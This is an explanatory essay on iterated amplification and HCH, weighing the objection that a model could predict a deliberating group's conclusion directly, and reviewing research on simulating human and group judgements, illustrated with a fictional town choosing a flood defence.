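# Is iterated amplification worth doing if models can predict what a deliberating group of humans would conclude?

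## What iterated amplification does, and what a direct predictor would do instead

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI model to answer questions that are too hard for any one person. In each round of training, a human answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model, and the next model learns to give the answers the assisted human gave. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea in the second half of the 2010s. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gave it a precise form and tested it on small algorithmic puzzles. A sceptic may doubt that the rounds are needed, since a model that can predict what a large group of people would conclude after deliberating could perhaps just give that conclusion.

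Iterated amplification is motivated by tasks that a person can neither do nor judge, because models learn from human examples or ratings. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the examples of designing a transit system and securing a large computer network. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) adds that where human judgement is systematically flawed, a model trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people miss.

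Iterated amplification remains a proposal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using oversight protocols of this kind in production. Bowkis and colleagues think it is unclear whether iterated amplification would work on the research tasks that worry them most, partly because some of the smaller questions would still require judgements on which experts disagree.

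### One round of training

In the amplification step, written Amplify(H, M), a human H and several copies of the current model M work together on one question. H usually works by decomposition, splitting the question into smaller ones whose answers H can combine. H asks a copy of M a first subquestion, reads the answer, and uses it to choose the next subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers the original question.

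This is slow, because every answer costs a person's time and several calls to the model. Distillation is the remedy: it means training a fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower system. One full round is therefore

M(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, M(n))),

where M(0) is an untrained model that answers at random. H stays the same person from round to round. Only the help improves.

Christiano and colleagues keep a transcript of each session, with the original question, every subquestion and subanswer, and the final answer. The next model trains only on the original question and the final answer, which serves as the label. The decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training". They regard this as an advantage, because solving a problem piece by piece can be much less efficient than seeing it whole, and the new model is free to find its own shortcuts. Another model learns from the transcripts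 to imitate H's part, choosing subquestions and combining subanswers, so that most of the training questions never reach a person.

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network quickly suggests promising moves. A search procedure amplifies the network by calling it many times to look further ahead and choose a better move. Training the network to predict that move then distils the search. Go has rules that determine who won, but most of the questions that interest Christiano have nothing similar. In iterated amplification, the only standard for a good answer comes from how H chooses the subquestions and weighs the answers to them.

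### Two rounds on a flood defence

Suppose that a river town can afford one flood defence. It could build a concrete wall along the bank, or it could dig storage basins upstream to hold back high water. H is an official in the planning office who has a quarter of an hour for each question and a folder of surveys, quotations and flood records far too thick to read in that time. (The town and its figures are fictional.)

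In the first round, H asks a copy of M(0) what the wall would cost and gets gibberish, so H ignores the copies and works alone. In fifteen minutes, H can answer small questions, such as the price of the wall (12 million) or its yearly upkeep (300,000). On the large question of which defence the town should build, H only has time to compare the wall's price with that of the basins, which cost 15 million, and so answers "the wall". M(1) trains on these answers and thousands of H's answers to other questions, and learns to respond as H would after fifteen minutes alone. It looks up single facts reliably and recommends the wall.

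In the second round, the same official, H, takes up the same question with four copies of M(1) to consult. H asks the first copy what each defence costs to build, and gets 12 million for the wall and 15 million for the basins. H asks the second what each costs in upkeep, and gets 300,000 a year for the wall and 100,000 for the basins. H asks the third how many homes each would protect in a flood as bad as the worst on record, and the answer is about 900 either way. H asks the fourth who would lose land, and the answer is two farmers upstream who are willing to sell. H calculates that over fifty years the wall would cost 27 million and the basins 20 million, and answers "the basins". That answer is the label used to train M(2), which then answers "the basins" at once, without subquestions or the official.

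A third round could go deeper, because a comparison that took H and four assistants in round two now takes only one question to M(2). H could use the other questions to ask about heavier rainfall in later decades, or about what happens to the town if a wall fails suddenly.

Some of what H adds is value judgements. Someone has to decide how much a pound spent in forty years counts against a pound spent today, and how much two farms count against a row of shops. Christiano and colleagues work through a similar case, a choice between two designs for a public transit system, and accept that combining the subanswers requires such judgements. They hope the model learns the values together with the facts.

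The example also shows that a round works only if H with four copies does better than one copy alone, even if only slightly. Christiano and colleagues say that a ten per cent improvement from ten copies would still give the next model something to learn. The training questions also have to include small ones. If M(1) had been trained only on large questions about which defence to build, it would have been no use to an official who wanted to know about upkeep.

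### The ideal at the end of the rounds

If H always consults four copies and distillation loses nothing, M(1) does the work of one official and M(2) the work of five. M(3) does the work of 21, because H now has four assistants who each do the work of five. M(n) does the work of 1 + 4 + … + 4ⁿ⁻¹ officials, or 349,525 after ten rounds. Each of these imaginary officials works for at most fifteen minutes and sees only one question and the answers to its subquestions.

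If the number of rounds grows without limit, the result is the structure that Christiano named HCH, a deliberately recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". HCH is a human who answers a question with help from other humans, each of whom has the same kind of help, and so on down an endless tree.

The reason that repeated rounds aim at this tree is fairly simple, and Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, sets it out. Training pushes M towards the answers of Amplify(H, M). The push stops only when the two agree, that is, when

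M = Amplify(H, M).

A model that satisfies this equation answers as H would with help from a model that does the same, and so on without end. This infinite recursion is HCH. Hubinger says a model would reach this ideal only if it predicted perfectly on every possible input, which would take unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. Any real model falls short, so HCH is useful mainly as a standard. If some problem needs a flash of insight that no tree of people working on small questions can reproduce, a model that imitates the tree perfectly will also fail on it.

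Distillation can use imitation or reward. With imitation, the next model learns to give the answer the assisted human would give. With reward, it proposes its own answers and learns to produce ones the assisted human rates highly. Hubinger points out that reward does not in general lead to HCH, because the tree at its limit contains approval-seeking models as well as people. Such models might come up with ideas no human would have had, or ideas that merely sound good. The sceptic's doubt applies most directly to imitation, where the model's only task is already to predict what people would say.

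### Three ways to obtain a group's answer

HCH is one way to arrange a large number of people. The town could instead bring three hundred residents together for a month and let everyone hear everyone else. The group conclusion is the single answer such a group gives after deliberating, such as "build the basins", without the record of how it got there.

Groups do not always reach a single answer on their own. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, examined 100 small groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to pick to test a rule. Between 24 and 57 per cent of the groups fully agreed by the end, depending largely on how one counts members who never spoke. Somebody therefore has to choose how to turn the members' final opinions into one answer. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language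 Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulate groups that discuss foreign-policy decisions. They use the median of the members' final answers in a group of equals, and the leader's choice in a group that has a leader.

Given such a rule, a computer could supply the group conclusion in three ways.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Record left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulate every member | The question and a description of each member | Each member's messages and final answer, which the rule turns into a group conclusion | A full transcript, with every step tied to a member |
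| Emulate the conversation as a whole | The question and a general description of the group | One text in several voices that ends in a conclusion | The text, but no separate account of any member |
| Predict only the conclusion | The question | The group conclusion | None |

Emulation in the strict sense means reproducing the steps of each member of a group, not only the group's result. Shao did this for the puzzle groups, with one language-model agent for each human participant. Each agent started from the answer its participant had given before the discussion. Shao withheld the solution and the real conversation, so the agents had to reach their own outcome by arguing. Zhu and colleagues instead build their simulated members from survey data, giving the model a respondent's answers about background, attitudes and personality, and a short narrative summary. Both methods need more computation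 with each added member and exchange, and simulating a month of talk among three hundred residents would take a very large amount. In return, the town could search the simulated discussion to find out which resident first raised the upkeep of the wall and whether anybody answered.

Emulating the conversation as a whole takes less compute, because one model writes all the parts. *Reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may already do something like this. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that their reasoning includes questions and answers, shifts of perspective and attempts to reconcile conflicting views, as if several people with different expertise were talking. This is good evidence that a single model can argue with itself from several perspectives. Because these voices don't represent particular people, it is much weaker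 evidence that the argument would go as it would among three hundred particular residents.

A direct predictor is a model that gives the group's conclusion from the question alone, without running or emulating the group. A town clerk who has sat through twenty years of council meetings can often do something similar, telling how a vote will go without going through the arguments. A direct predictor would do this for groups that are too large or too slow to convene. Like the clerk's hunch, its answer would come with no record of the reasoning. If it returned "the wall" because it had compared building prices and ignored upkeep, nothing in the answer would show the error.

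In use, M(2), the product of iterated amplification, looks much like a direct predictor, since both take a question and give an answer with nothing in between for anyone to read. They differ in what they learned to predict. In each round of amplification, the model learns to predict the answers of one official with four assistants, a system the town can run in a quarter of an hour. The direct predictor has to predict the verdict of the whole tree, or of the whole assembly, from the question in one step.

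## The objection, premise by premise

The argument for predicting the whole group's verdict in one step comes from LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long discussed AI safety. A user called Chantiel posted a question there, *Is iterated amplification really more powerful than imitation?* The forum's page of posts on *iterated amplification* dates the question to 2 August 2021 and lists it with five points and no comments. Soon afterwards, in *Chantiel's Shortform*, a page for brief notes, Chantiel asked why the point had attracted so little attention. That note drew replies, and most of the objection comes from that exchange.

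### From imitation to one large step

The original question was about plain imitation, in which developers have models that imitate human researchers well and let them work. Human researchers improve AI systems, so the imitators could too. They could read about iterated amplification and carry it out themselves if they thought it was the best way to become more capable, or use something better if they found it. Chantiel imagines imitators who notice that their own method of finding a path is clumsy, write a faster program for it and modify themselves to use it. Developers who fix the rounds of amplification in advance give up this flexibility.

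The first person to reply in the shortform thread doubted that anyone would have imitations this good, because realistic ones might behave sensibly only briefly and in familiar situations. Chantiel answered that a model needs a broad understanding of people for almost any useful job. To make films, for example, a model has to predict what viewers would find confusing and what they would count as a happy ending, in every situation a film might contain.

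Chantiel then granted, for the sake of argument, that imitation might not be enough, but said that a single amplification step would be. Chantiel argued that a large enough group of intelligent people with unlimited time could solve pretty much anything that HCH could. The group might not have to be very large. A few top researchers are often responsible for much of the progress in a field, so 100 or 1,000 of them working together might be enough.

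If the group did have to be much larger, emulating every member could take too much compute. Chantiel proposes training a second model to approximate the output of very large computations. Developers would define a computation in which an enormous number of emulated people interact, and the second model would estimate the group's output without emulating each person, much as a physicist can calculate a planet's gravitational pull without tracking its atoms. The model could also skip anyone who would contribute nothing to the result.

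This approximator is a direct predictor, and it makes the objection much more ambitious. Chantiel first asked for a simpler way to train, then proposed that nobody, human or emulated, need deliberate when a question comes in. Chantiel also saw that good training examples would be hard to get, because finding the exact output of a large computation takes a lot of compute. Chantiel suggested training on computations small enough to run in full, in the hope that the skill of approximating would carry over to larger ones.

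### Six premises and three conclusions

Put in order, the argument has six premises:

1. A large enough group of people with enough time can answer any question that iterated amplification can answer.
2. Models can already predict what groups of people conclude.
3. A model can predict the result of hard deliberation without going through the steps.
4. Developers can afford the training examples without iteration.
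5. One large approximation adds less error than many small ones.
6. A direct predictor is no less trustworthy than a model trained in rounds.

Chantiel asserts premise 1 and argues for premises 3 and 5. Premise 4 is closer to a hope. Something like premise 6 appears in the original question, where Chantiel sees no reason why pure imitation should be more dangerous than repeated distillation. Premise 2 is a later addition, since in 2021 Chantiel proposed training an approximator and didn't say that one existed. A sceptic today has more evidence for premise 2, because researchers such as Zhu and colleagues now use language models to predict the results of group experiments.

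People who accept some or all of these premises could draw three different conclusions, which would lead to very different plans for the river town choosing between a wall and storage basins. The town might train a model on the existing records of councils and public inquiries, and never ask an official to work with a model. It might convene three hundred residents on each of a set of training questions, and train a model once on their conclusions. Or it might train a model in any way it likes, including in rounds, and simply not convene anyone when a new question arises.

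| Conclusion | What the developers give up | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No amplification | Any stage at which people deliberate with copies of a model, or a group deliberates, to produce labels | 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, with premise 2 true of hard questions |
| No iteration | Every round after the first | 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 |
| No group run at the time of use | Running the group, or an emulation of it, for each new question | 3 |

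The boldest of these, dropping amplification altogether, depends very heavily on premise 2, because the existing record contains few cases in which a large group spent months on a question that no individual could answer. A model could predict ordinary committees very well and still have learned nothing about such cases. The argument in the original question has the same conclusion but uses imitations of individual researchers, so it depends on those imitations being very good rather than on the premise about groups.

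Iterated amplification doesn't require running a group at the time of use, so being able to skip the group then is no objection to it. The output of M(2), the model from the second round, is already that the town should build the basins, without a group's input. A defender of amplification can therefore accept that a fast model should replace the group in daily use and still argue that the model needs many rounds of training before it can do so.

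Chantiel first suggested that imitation might make amplification unnecessary, but later, in the shortform comments, proposed using a single amplification step. A commenter replied that repeated amplification can draw models with different starting points towards the same behaviour, which would help when the original training data come from the wrong situations. Chantiel accepted that iteration might have advantages of this kind, and asked only whether amplification without iteration was a viable alternative. This weaker position still threatens the method, because a single step would remove most of the work in iterated amplification.

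### The shared ceiling

Premise 1 is the easiest to test, because much of it follows from the definitions. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up reasoning, writes f(x, n) for a procedure that takes a task x, makes at most n calls to a human worker who has fifteen minutes for each call, and returns a solution.

Let T(1) be the town's official working alone, and let T(n+1) be the official with four assistants who each answer as T(n) would. T(10) is a procedure of Ought's kind that makes 349,525 calls, one for each official in the ten-round tree. If distillation loses nothing, M(n) answers as T(n) does for every n from 1 to 10.

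A perfect direct predictor of T(10) also gives T(10)'s answers, by definition, including every mistake that the tree of officials would make. The two models are therefore the same function from questions to answers, though the code that computes it may differ.

A perfect direct predictor of HCH and the ideal limit of iterated amplification are therefore the same function, provided the tree's answers converge as it gets deeper. They might not. If an official passed every question unread to an assistant and repeated the answer, any M would satisfy the equation M = Amplify(H, M). Any sensible official does some of the work, but the condition matters to both sides, because without it neither model has a definite answer to learn.

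The group of people in premise 1 need not be organized as a tree, but it can act one out. T(10) takes 349,525 quarter-hours, or about 87,000 hours of work. If the subquestions can be worked on in parallel, three hundred residents, each as able as the official, could finish in about 290 hours apiece, a little over seven working weeks. If every official has to read one answer before choosing the next subquestion, the sessions must run one after another, which takes ten years around the clock. Premise 1 allows for this, since it gives the group as much time as it needs.

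In an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who doubts that the scheme can work, Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a human think for arbitrarily long. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter, even if each person has only a short time.

Defenders of amplification therefore can't argue that the rounds lead to wisdom no group of people could reach, and the sceptic can't argue that a direct predictor of HCH would give better answers than a perfectly amplified model. If some deliberations are too intricate for any fast model to give their results unaided, both M(10) and the direct predictor fail on them.

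The dispute is therefore about training. Iterated amplification reaches T(10) through T(1), T(2) and so on, while the direct predictor has to learn T(10) with no T(9) to build on. The two methods would produce identical models if training were perfect, but they can produce very different ones when it isn't. The questions are whether a model can learn T(10) directly, what resources that would take, and whether anyone could tell if it had failed.

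The definitions leave one gap in premise 1. The premise concerns what a group *can* answer, whereas a direct predictor gives what the group *would* answer. Three hundred residents with unlimited time might organise themselves into an efficient tree, or they might split into factions or defer to whoever talks longest. The sceptic can fix this by specifying the group's procedure as well as its members, but then has to train the predictor on groups or emulations that actually follow that procedure.

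### Members who cannot pass on what they learn

In HCH, each person works for only a short session and remembers no earlier ones. A business owner with no legal training might learn in a year to draft a sound contract, but it is much less obvious that any number of copies of that owner could draft one just as well if each had fifteen minutes and no memory of the others' work.

Yudkowsky pressed this case against Christiano with an example from mathematics. He supposes that each member of the system starts the day knowing only arithmetic, is bright enough to grasp algebra by evening, and then stops working for good. He asks how such a system could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that draws on how quickly slopes change, when no member works long enough to understand calculus. The members could follow written rules that add up to the right computation,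 as a clerk could work through a computer program by hand without knowing its purpose. But then any understanding would be in the rules, and no member could check what they would produce.

Defenders answer that members can leave notes. They argue that if someone can write a piece of mathematics down formally, a later member can take it one step further, and that intuition only speeds up what the formal steps would eventually reach. Science does pass on a great deal this way, but it is unclear how much of an expert's knowledge notes could preserve. An engineer who has watched the town's river for twenty years may sense that a certain pattern of rain and frozen ground is dangerous. An official with fifteen minutes can use that knowledge only if someone thought to write it down and someone else thinks to ask for it.

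This case favours the sceptic on premise 1. If short-lived members can't accumulate understanding, that lowers the ceiling of HCH, and therefore of iterated amplification. It doesn't limit a group whose members stay together for years and learn from each other. Such a group can do anything a series of short-lived strangers can, and it can also remember, so premise 1 comfortably holds for it.

But someone has to provide the training examples. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky reports that Christiano limited the imitated people to a day because nobody could collect enough labelled cases if each person had to work for a month. The sceptic's direct predictor faces the same limit. If it is trained on short sessions, it learns what people conclude in short sessions, and it has no obvious way to learn what the same people would have understood after a year. This makes conclusions hardest to collect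 from the group that most clearly surpasses HCH.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Years before Chantiel's question, Christiano himself had relied on predicting a deliberation that is never carried out. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), he considered how to give a very powerful AI system a goal that nobody knows how to write down. Indirect normativity means specifying a goal by describing a process that would find it. Christiano's process was an idealised deliberation in which a mathematically specified human has practically unlimited time and computing power to reflect, then states what the AI should pursue.

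Nobody could run this deliberation in any feasible time, so the AI would have to form its best guess about the outcome, as people form views about mathematical facts they can't compute. In this respect the 2012 proposal goes further than a direct predictor of a town meeting. But it assumes an AI that is already extremely good at such guesses, and doesn't explain how to train one. Iterated amplification at least offers a training procedure, and an ordinary official can carry out the first round.

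The closest precedent for Chantiel's argument is Michael Cohen's *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), another LessWrong post. Cohen asked whether enough fast imitations of people could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. To collect data, he would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and other files, and let them respond at the keyboard. The learner would treat their keystrokes as actions and everything between keystrokes as observations. It would choose the policy (a rule for what to do next) that was most probable given those data and its prior assumptions, and freeze it once it was good enough.

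Cohen's learner imitates the household as a unit. If two residents argue for an hour over what to type, the data includes only what they type. This makes the learner partly like a direct predictor of a group's conclusion, which leaves out both the argument and the intermediate actions. But the learner still has to carry out a long task one action at a time, and a reader could follow those actions.

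In the comments, Cohen worked out a version that would know when to ask for help. The learner keeps a weighted set of candidate programs for how the household behaves. Before each action, it calculates how much it expects to learn from seeing what the people would do. If that quantity is above a threshold ε, the people choose the action, and otherwise the learner imitates them. Cohen gives a bound for the second case. The gap between the household's true behaviour and the learner's prediction, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), stays below

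ε / w,

where w is the weight the learner currently gives to the true program. With ε at 0.001 and w at one tenth, the gap is below 0.01. If w is one in a million, the bound is 1,000 and guarantees almost nothing. The rule also presupposes that the true program is in the set, and that people can step in and answer. With a household this is easy enough. On a question that would take an assembly ten years, nobody can step in.

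Cohen thought imitated households might work better than HCH because HCH has a fixed tree, whereas imitated people in a flexible organisation could move effort to where it was needed and change how they communicate. He also noticed that if the real human in HCH always acts as the manager, the model gets no further training in subordinates' work, such as making a good spreadsheet for a manager to read. Developers could fix this, as Cohen acknowledged, by giving the human a suitable mix of tasks, but they would have to design that mix.

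Wei Dai, one of the main commenters, pointed out that Cohen's scheme also has the memory problem. The imitations would run much faster than people, so the people who supply new data can't have seen everything the imitations have done. Cohen replied that these people could review the record before acting, or perhaps only the last hundred or so actions. Wei Dai concluded that a perfect imitation would then resemble a programmer who loses all memory between steps and has to rely on notes. Cohen agreed, adding that a single step could be a large piece of the program. He had already withdrawn a suggestion that the imitations might learn new skills from a textbook. So a directly imitated group would still have short-lived members if the people who provide the examples work in short sessions.

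Wei Dai also argued that imitation wastes effort. A model that imitates people has to reproduce their odd habits and chance memories, whether or not these matter to the task, while an AI that pursues a goal can ignore them. Cohen answered that the imitator only has to model people in the situations they will face. A direct predictor has an advantage that neither of them discussed, because it can ignore any quirk that doesn't change the verdict. For example, it has to predict whether a resident's story would swing the vote, but not how the resident would tell it.

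Much of the remaining discussion concerned safety. Another commenter, shminux, feared that imitations of people who are harmless in ordinary life might become dangerous once they had great power. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises the possibility that a model could learn to plan as people do without learning the limits they place on their plans. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that advanced imitators would threaten humanity with extinction and explain why they think each fails.

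One commenter asked whether learning a household's policy would take an enormous amount of observation. Cohen replied, "Yes, although we could start now." That is a reasonable answer for a household at a keyboard, because people at work produce new actions all day, but an assembly that deliberates for a month on each question would produce only twelve labels a year.

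## How well models predict what people and groups conclude

Premise 2 is that models can already predict what groups of people conclude. A model might predict how one person will answer a survey question, what share of a country holds an opinion, or what three hundred residents will decide after deliberating for a month. The sceptic's argument depends on the third kind of prediction, but researchers have mostly tested the first two because surveys are much more common than long deliberations.

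### An early attempt with slow judgements

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to predict what people would conclude after spending time on a question. The project was closely linked to iterated amplification. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains that distillation in the early rounds, when the help is still weak, is much like predicting a slow human judgement. M(1), for instance, has to predict what one official will answer after a quarter of an hour. Defenders of amplification therefore rely on some of the same predictive ability as the sceptic, though they can start with one person and a short session.

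Evans and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people on two tasks. In the estimation task, participants judged whether statements such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg" were true, without looking anything up. In the political task, they judged claims by American politicians and journalists and could search the web. They gave every answer as a probability. For each estimation question, participants had 15 seconds to make a fast judgement, another 60 to revise it into a medium one, and another 180 to reach a slow one. For political claims, the limits were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, so even the slow judgements took no more than eight minutes in total.

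Evans and colleagues trained the algorithms on a mixture of fast, medium and slow judgements, then tested them on predicting slow judgements they hadn't seen. They scored the predictions by mean squared error, so lower scores are better. If a participant answered 0.9 and the algorithm predicted 0.7, the squared error was 0.04.

| Prediction method | Political claims | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
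| Best algorithm, all training data | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Same algorithm, without 97% of the slow judgements | 0.127 | 0.114 |
| Know the truth and predict people's average answer given it | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| Know the truth and predict it with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |

The best algorithm's error was about 10 per cent lower than that of a constant guess on political claims and 29 per cent lower on estimation. It pooled everybody's answers to the same question and modelled how those answers changed over time, without using the question's text or the participant's identity. This works only if other people have already answered the question, whereas a direct predictor has only the question. Evans and colleagues acknowledged that models of this kind could not generalise to questions no human had yet answered.

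In the last row of the table, an algorithm that always had the correct answer, and predicted that people would give it with certainty, did much worse than one that always predicted 50 per cent. People hedge and make mistakes, and a good model of them has to predict both. More knowledge of the world therefore doesn't automatically make a model better at predicting what a group will conclude.

Evans and colleagues blamed their data for the weak results. The slow judgements were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than they had expected, so there was little effect of deliberation to predict. They also struggled to distinguish real differences between participants from noise, and couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were equally skilled. That left the algorithms little to learn about individuals. And each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the language models of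 the time to learn from the wording without memorising the examples. They recommended harder tasks, on which accuracy improves gradually with extra work, and richer answers than a single probability.

Better tasks could fix the first problem, and better language models could fix the last. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against premise 2 today. It isn't evidence for the premise either, because one person searching the web for eight minutes is very different from three hundred people arguing for a month.

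### Forecasting what a researcher will conclude

People did rather better at a similar task. In a later experiment inspired by iterated amplification, forecasters predicted what Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a generalist researcher, would conclude about a set of historical claims before she studied them. One claim was that Britain's laws before the Industrial Revolution were more favourable to industry than continental Europe's. The organisers picked a random sample of the claims for her to investigate, and the forecasters didn't know which ones she would get, so they had a reason to try hard on all of them.

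Forecasters from a mailing list of people interested in the subject predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions with an average logarithmic score of about −0.5, roughly what someone would get by giving a 70 per cent chance to something that then happens (log₂ 0.7 ≈ −0.5). Online crowdworkers scored about −4, as if they had given it a 5 per cent chance. Van Nostrand's own guesses before she did the work were about as bad as the crowdworkers'.

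This result is encouraging for the sceptic, since it shows that outsiders can sometimes predict what an investigation will conclude without carrying it out. But Van Nostrand saw some of the forecasters' comments while she was still deciding, which may have pulled her conclusions towards their predictions. The sample was also small. The forecasters could do some research of their own, so they weren't necessarily skipping the deliberation. Using them didn't save money either, since each unit of resources spent on the successful group produced about 72 per cent as much value as spending it on Van Nostrand directly.

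### Opinions that people hold separately

Language models can read a question, which most algorithms of 2018 couldn't, and researchers now use them to stand in for particular people. A *digital twin* is a model that predicts a person's answer to a new question from their answers to many earlier ones. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a dataset for building such twins, in which more than 2,000 people in the United States answered over 500 questions. Twins built from it reached 87 per cent of the test-retest benchmark, the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. If people repeated themselves 80 per cent of the time, these twins would match them about 70 per cent of the time.

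That figure can overstate how well twins predict individuals. Suppose that nearly everyone in the river town wants protection from floods and nearly everyone opposes a higher property tax. A twin that gives those two answers for every resident will look accurate, but it can't pick out the few who disagree. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore measures, one question at a time, how well the twins' answers track differences between people. The correlation is modest, about as strong as that between height and intelligence. Twins given detailed information about a person still do better than models given less.

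Some twins can at least identify their safer predictions. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a twin answered survey questions for a crowdworker when its confidence was above 75 per cent and left the rest to the human. It answered 1,933 of 3,784 questions (51 per cent), with an average error of 0.97 on a seven-point scale. The paper describes this as a high degree of accuracy, but it's less impressive given that always choosing the middle of the scale would give an average error of only 1.7 even if people's answers were spread evenly over all seven points.

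Errors about individuals might not matter much for a group. If a model overstates one resident's support for the wall and understates another's, the errors cancel in the total, but if it overstates everyone's support, they add up.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found errors of this second kind. They had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol answer eight policy questions as 640 fictional Korean citizens, each with a given sex, age, education, region and life story, and compared the answers with two national surveys of about 3,000 people each. All the simulated citizens preferred more flexible working hours for parents to higher parental-leave pay, but only 61 per cent of real respondents did. Across the eight questions, the simulated shares differed from the real ones by an average of 31 percentage points. Predicting an even split on every question would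 have been off by only about nine points, because the real public was fairly divided on all of them.

The personal details made the simulation only somewhat more accurate. With no description of a citizen, the average miss was 41 points. Four demographic facts reduced it to 30, and adding the life story brought no further improvement. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group favouring a policy more than another, the simulation got the direction right in 49 and reversed it in 51. Five other models had average misses of between 23 and 31 points, still too large for the method to be reliable.

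Jang and colleagues tested models that had no special training on Korean surveys, with extended reasoning switched off. A model trained for this task might do much better. The researchers also had the model play each citizen and then added up the answers, whereas a direct predictor would estimate the total directly. Such a predictor could give 61 per cent for flexible hours without being able to play any one citizen convincingly. The result is therefore strong evidence against this way of emulating a public, but only weak evidence against direct prediction.

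### What discussion changes

Discussion can change people's opinions, so a good survey taken beforehand and a voting rule may not be enough to predict a group's conclusion. The usual way to test for such changes is a *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers survey a representative sample of the public, give participants balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), research by Fishkin and colleagues often finds substantial changes in average opinion between the two surveys.

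A simple model of discussion can't produce such changes. Suppose that each member starts with an opinion x and moves the same fraction a of the way towards the group's average m:

x′ = x + a(m − x).

If three residents rate the basins 2, 5 and 8 out of 10 and each moves a third of the way to the average, they end at 3, 5 and 7, with the same average and in the same order. If they keep moving by any fixed fraction between 0 and 1, repeated discussion shrinks their differences towards zero but never changes the average or the order. Classic models give members different amounts of influence, which allows the average to move, but they also generally predict a drift towards consensus. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) finds that many such models fail to explain *opinion mixing*, in which participants change places relative to one another. A predictor of group conclusions therefore has to account for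 these changes, which neither a survey nor simple averaging captures.

Jang and colleagues tested language models on a real case. In 2017, a South Korean committee convened a panel to decide whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each of six models, Jang and colleagues built 498 *agents*, simulated participants who each had the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real person who had answered the committee's first survey. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in 83 groups of six for three rounds. In a control condition, which they call a sealed monologue, each agent wrote the same number of contributions but never saw anyone else's.

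The table gives the percentage who favoured resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| Lowest of the six models | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Highest of the six models | 89.0 | 63.3 | 49.1 | 48.6 |

All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction, though the real panel had a clear majority for resuming it. The closest simulation missed the final share by ten points. A prediction that the share would not change during deliberation would have missed by 2.2 points.

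That simple prediction would fail on the many polls in which the average does move, but it is still the baseline that any predictor of deliberation should have to beat. Even here, opinions may have been less stable than they appear. The percentages leave out people who had not chosen a side, and the committee didn't publish individual answers from the later surveys, so many participants could have changed their answers in ways that cancelled out.

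The simulated groups' conclusions also depended surprisingly little on discussion. For every model, the final share after debate was within nine points of the share after the sealed monologue. In a separate experiment on the survey questions, between 35 and 50 per cent of agents changed sides over three rounds, but in five of the six models the groups reached almost the same result whether or not the agents could see each other's contributions. When Jang and colleagues showed agents an argument against their own position, fewer switched if it was labelled as another participant's than if it had no label. Between 81 and 93 per cent switched if it was labelled as their own previous turn, which is not how people generally behave in a meeting.

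Other simulations have the opposite fault. Zhu and colleagues simulated groups discussing foreign policy and found that deliberation seldom changed the agents' initial preferences substantially, partly because each agent kept to a stable persona. In some groups, the final preferences were distributed exactly as in the first round, and the result depended entirely on the rule for combining them. For example, if five residents want to spend 5, 5, 8, 12 and 15 million on flood defence, the most common answer is 5, the median is 8, and a requirement of unanimity produces no decision. When Jang and colleagues added a single line reminding agents of their starting position, far fewer agents changed sides. The amount of persuasion in a simulated debate thus depends heavily on how the researcher writes the instructions, which can explain at least some of the difference between the two sets of results.

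Both studies concern matters of opinion, whereas Shao's card puzzle has a right answer. The real discussions come from a public collection of 500, whose 1,974 participants gave their answers before and after talking. Shao's simulated groups agreed more often than the real groups had. This is a serious defect in a tool for predicting group conclusions, because it would predict agreement in some groups that stayed divided. The sceptic could still make good use of the collection itself, by testing whether a model can predict each group's final answer without simulating the discussion. But the groups had about four members each and discussed only one kind of puzzle, in short text chats.

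### A memory of the verdict

Jang and colleagues also came close to testing a direct predictor when they asked each of the six models, without a persona, what the Shin-Kori panel had recommended. All six correctly answered that it had recommended resuming construction, including the models that had reached the wrong verdict by emulation.

The models almost certainly remembered the panel's decision. The panel reported in 2017, so news of the decision had years to enter their training data. The same models might do no better than chance on a panel that meets next month. To check whether memory had affected the simulations, Jang and colleagues repeated them with a fictional name for the plant. No model came more than two points closer to the real panel, and three moved further away.

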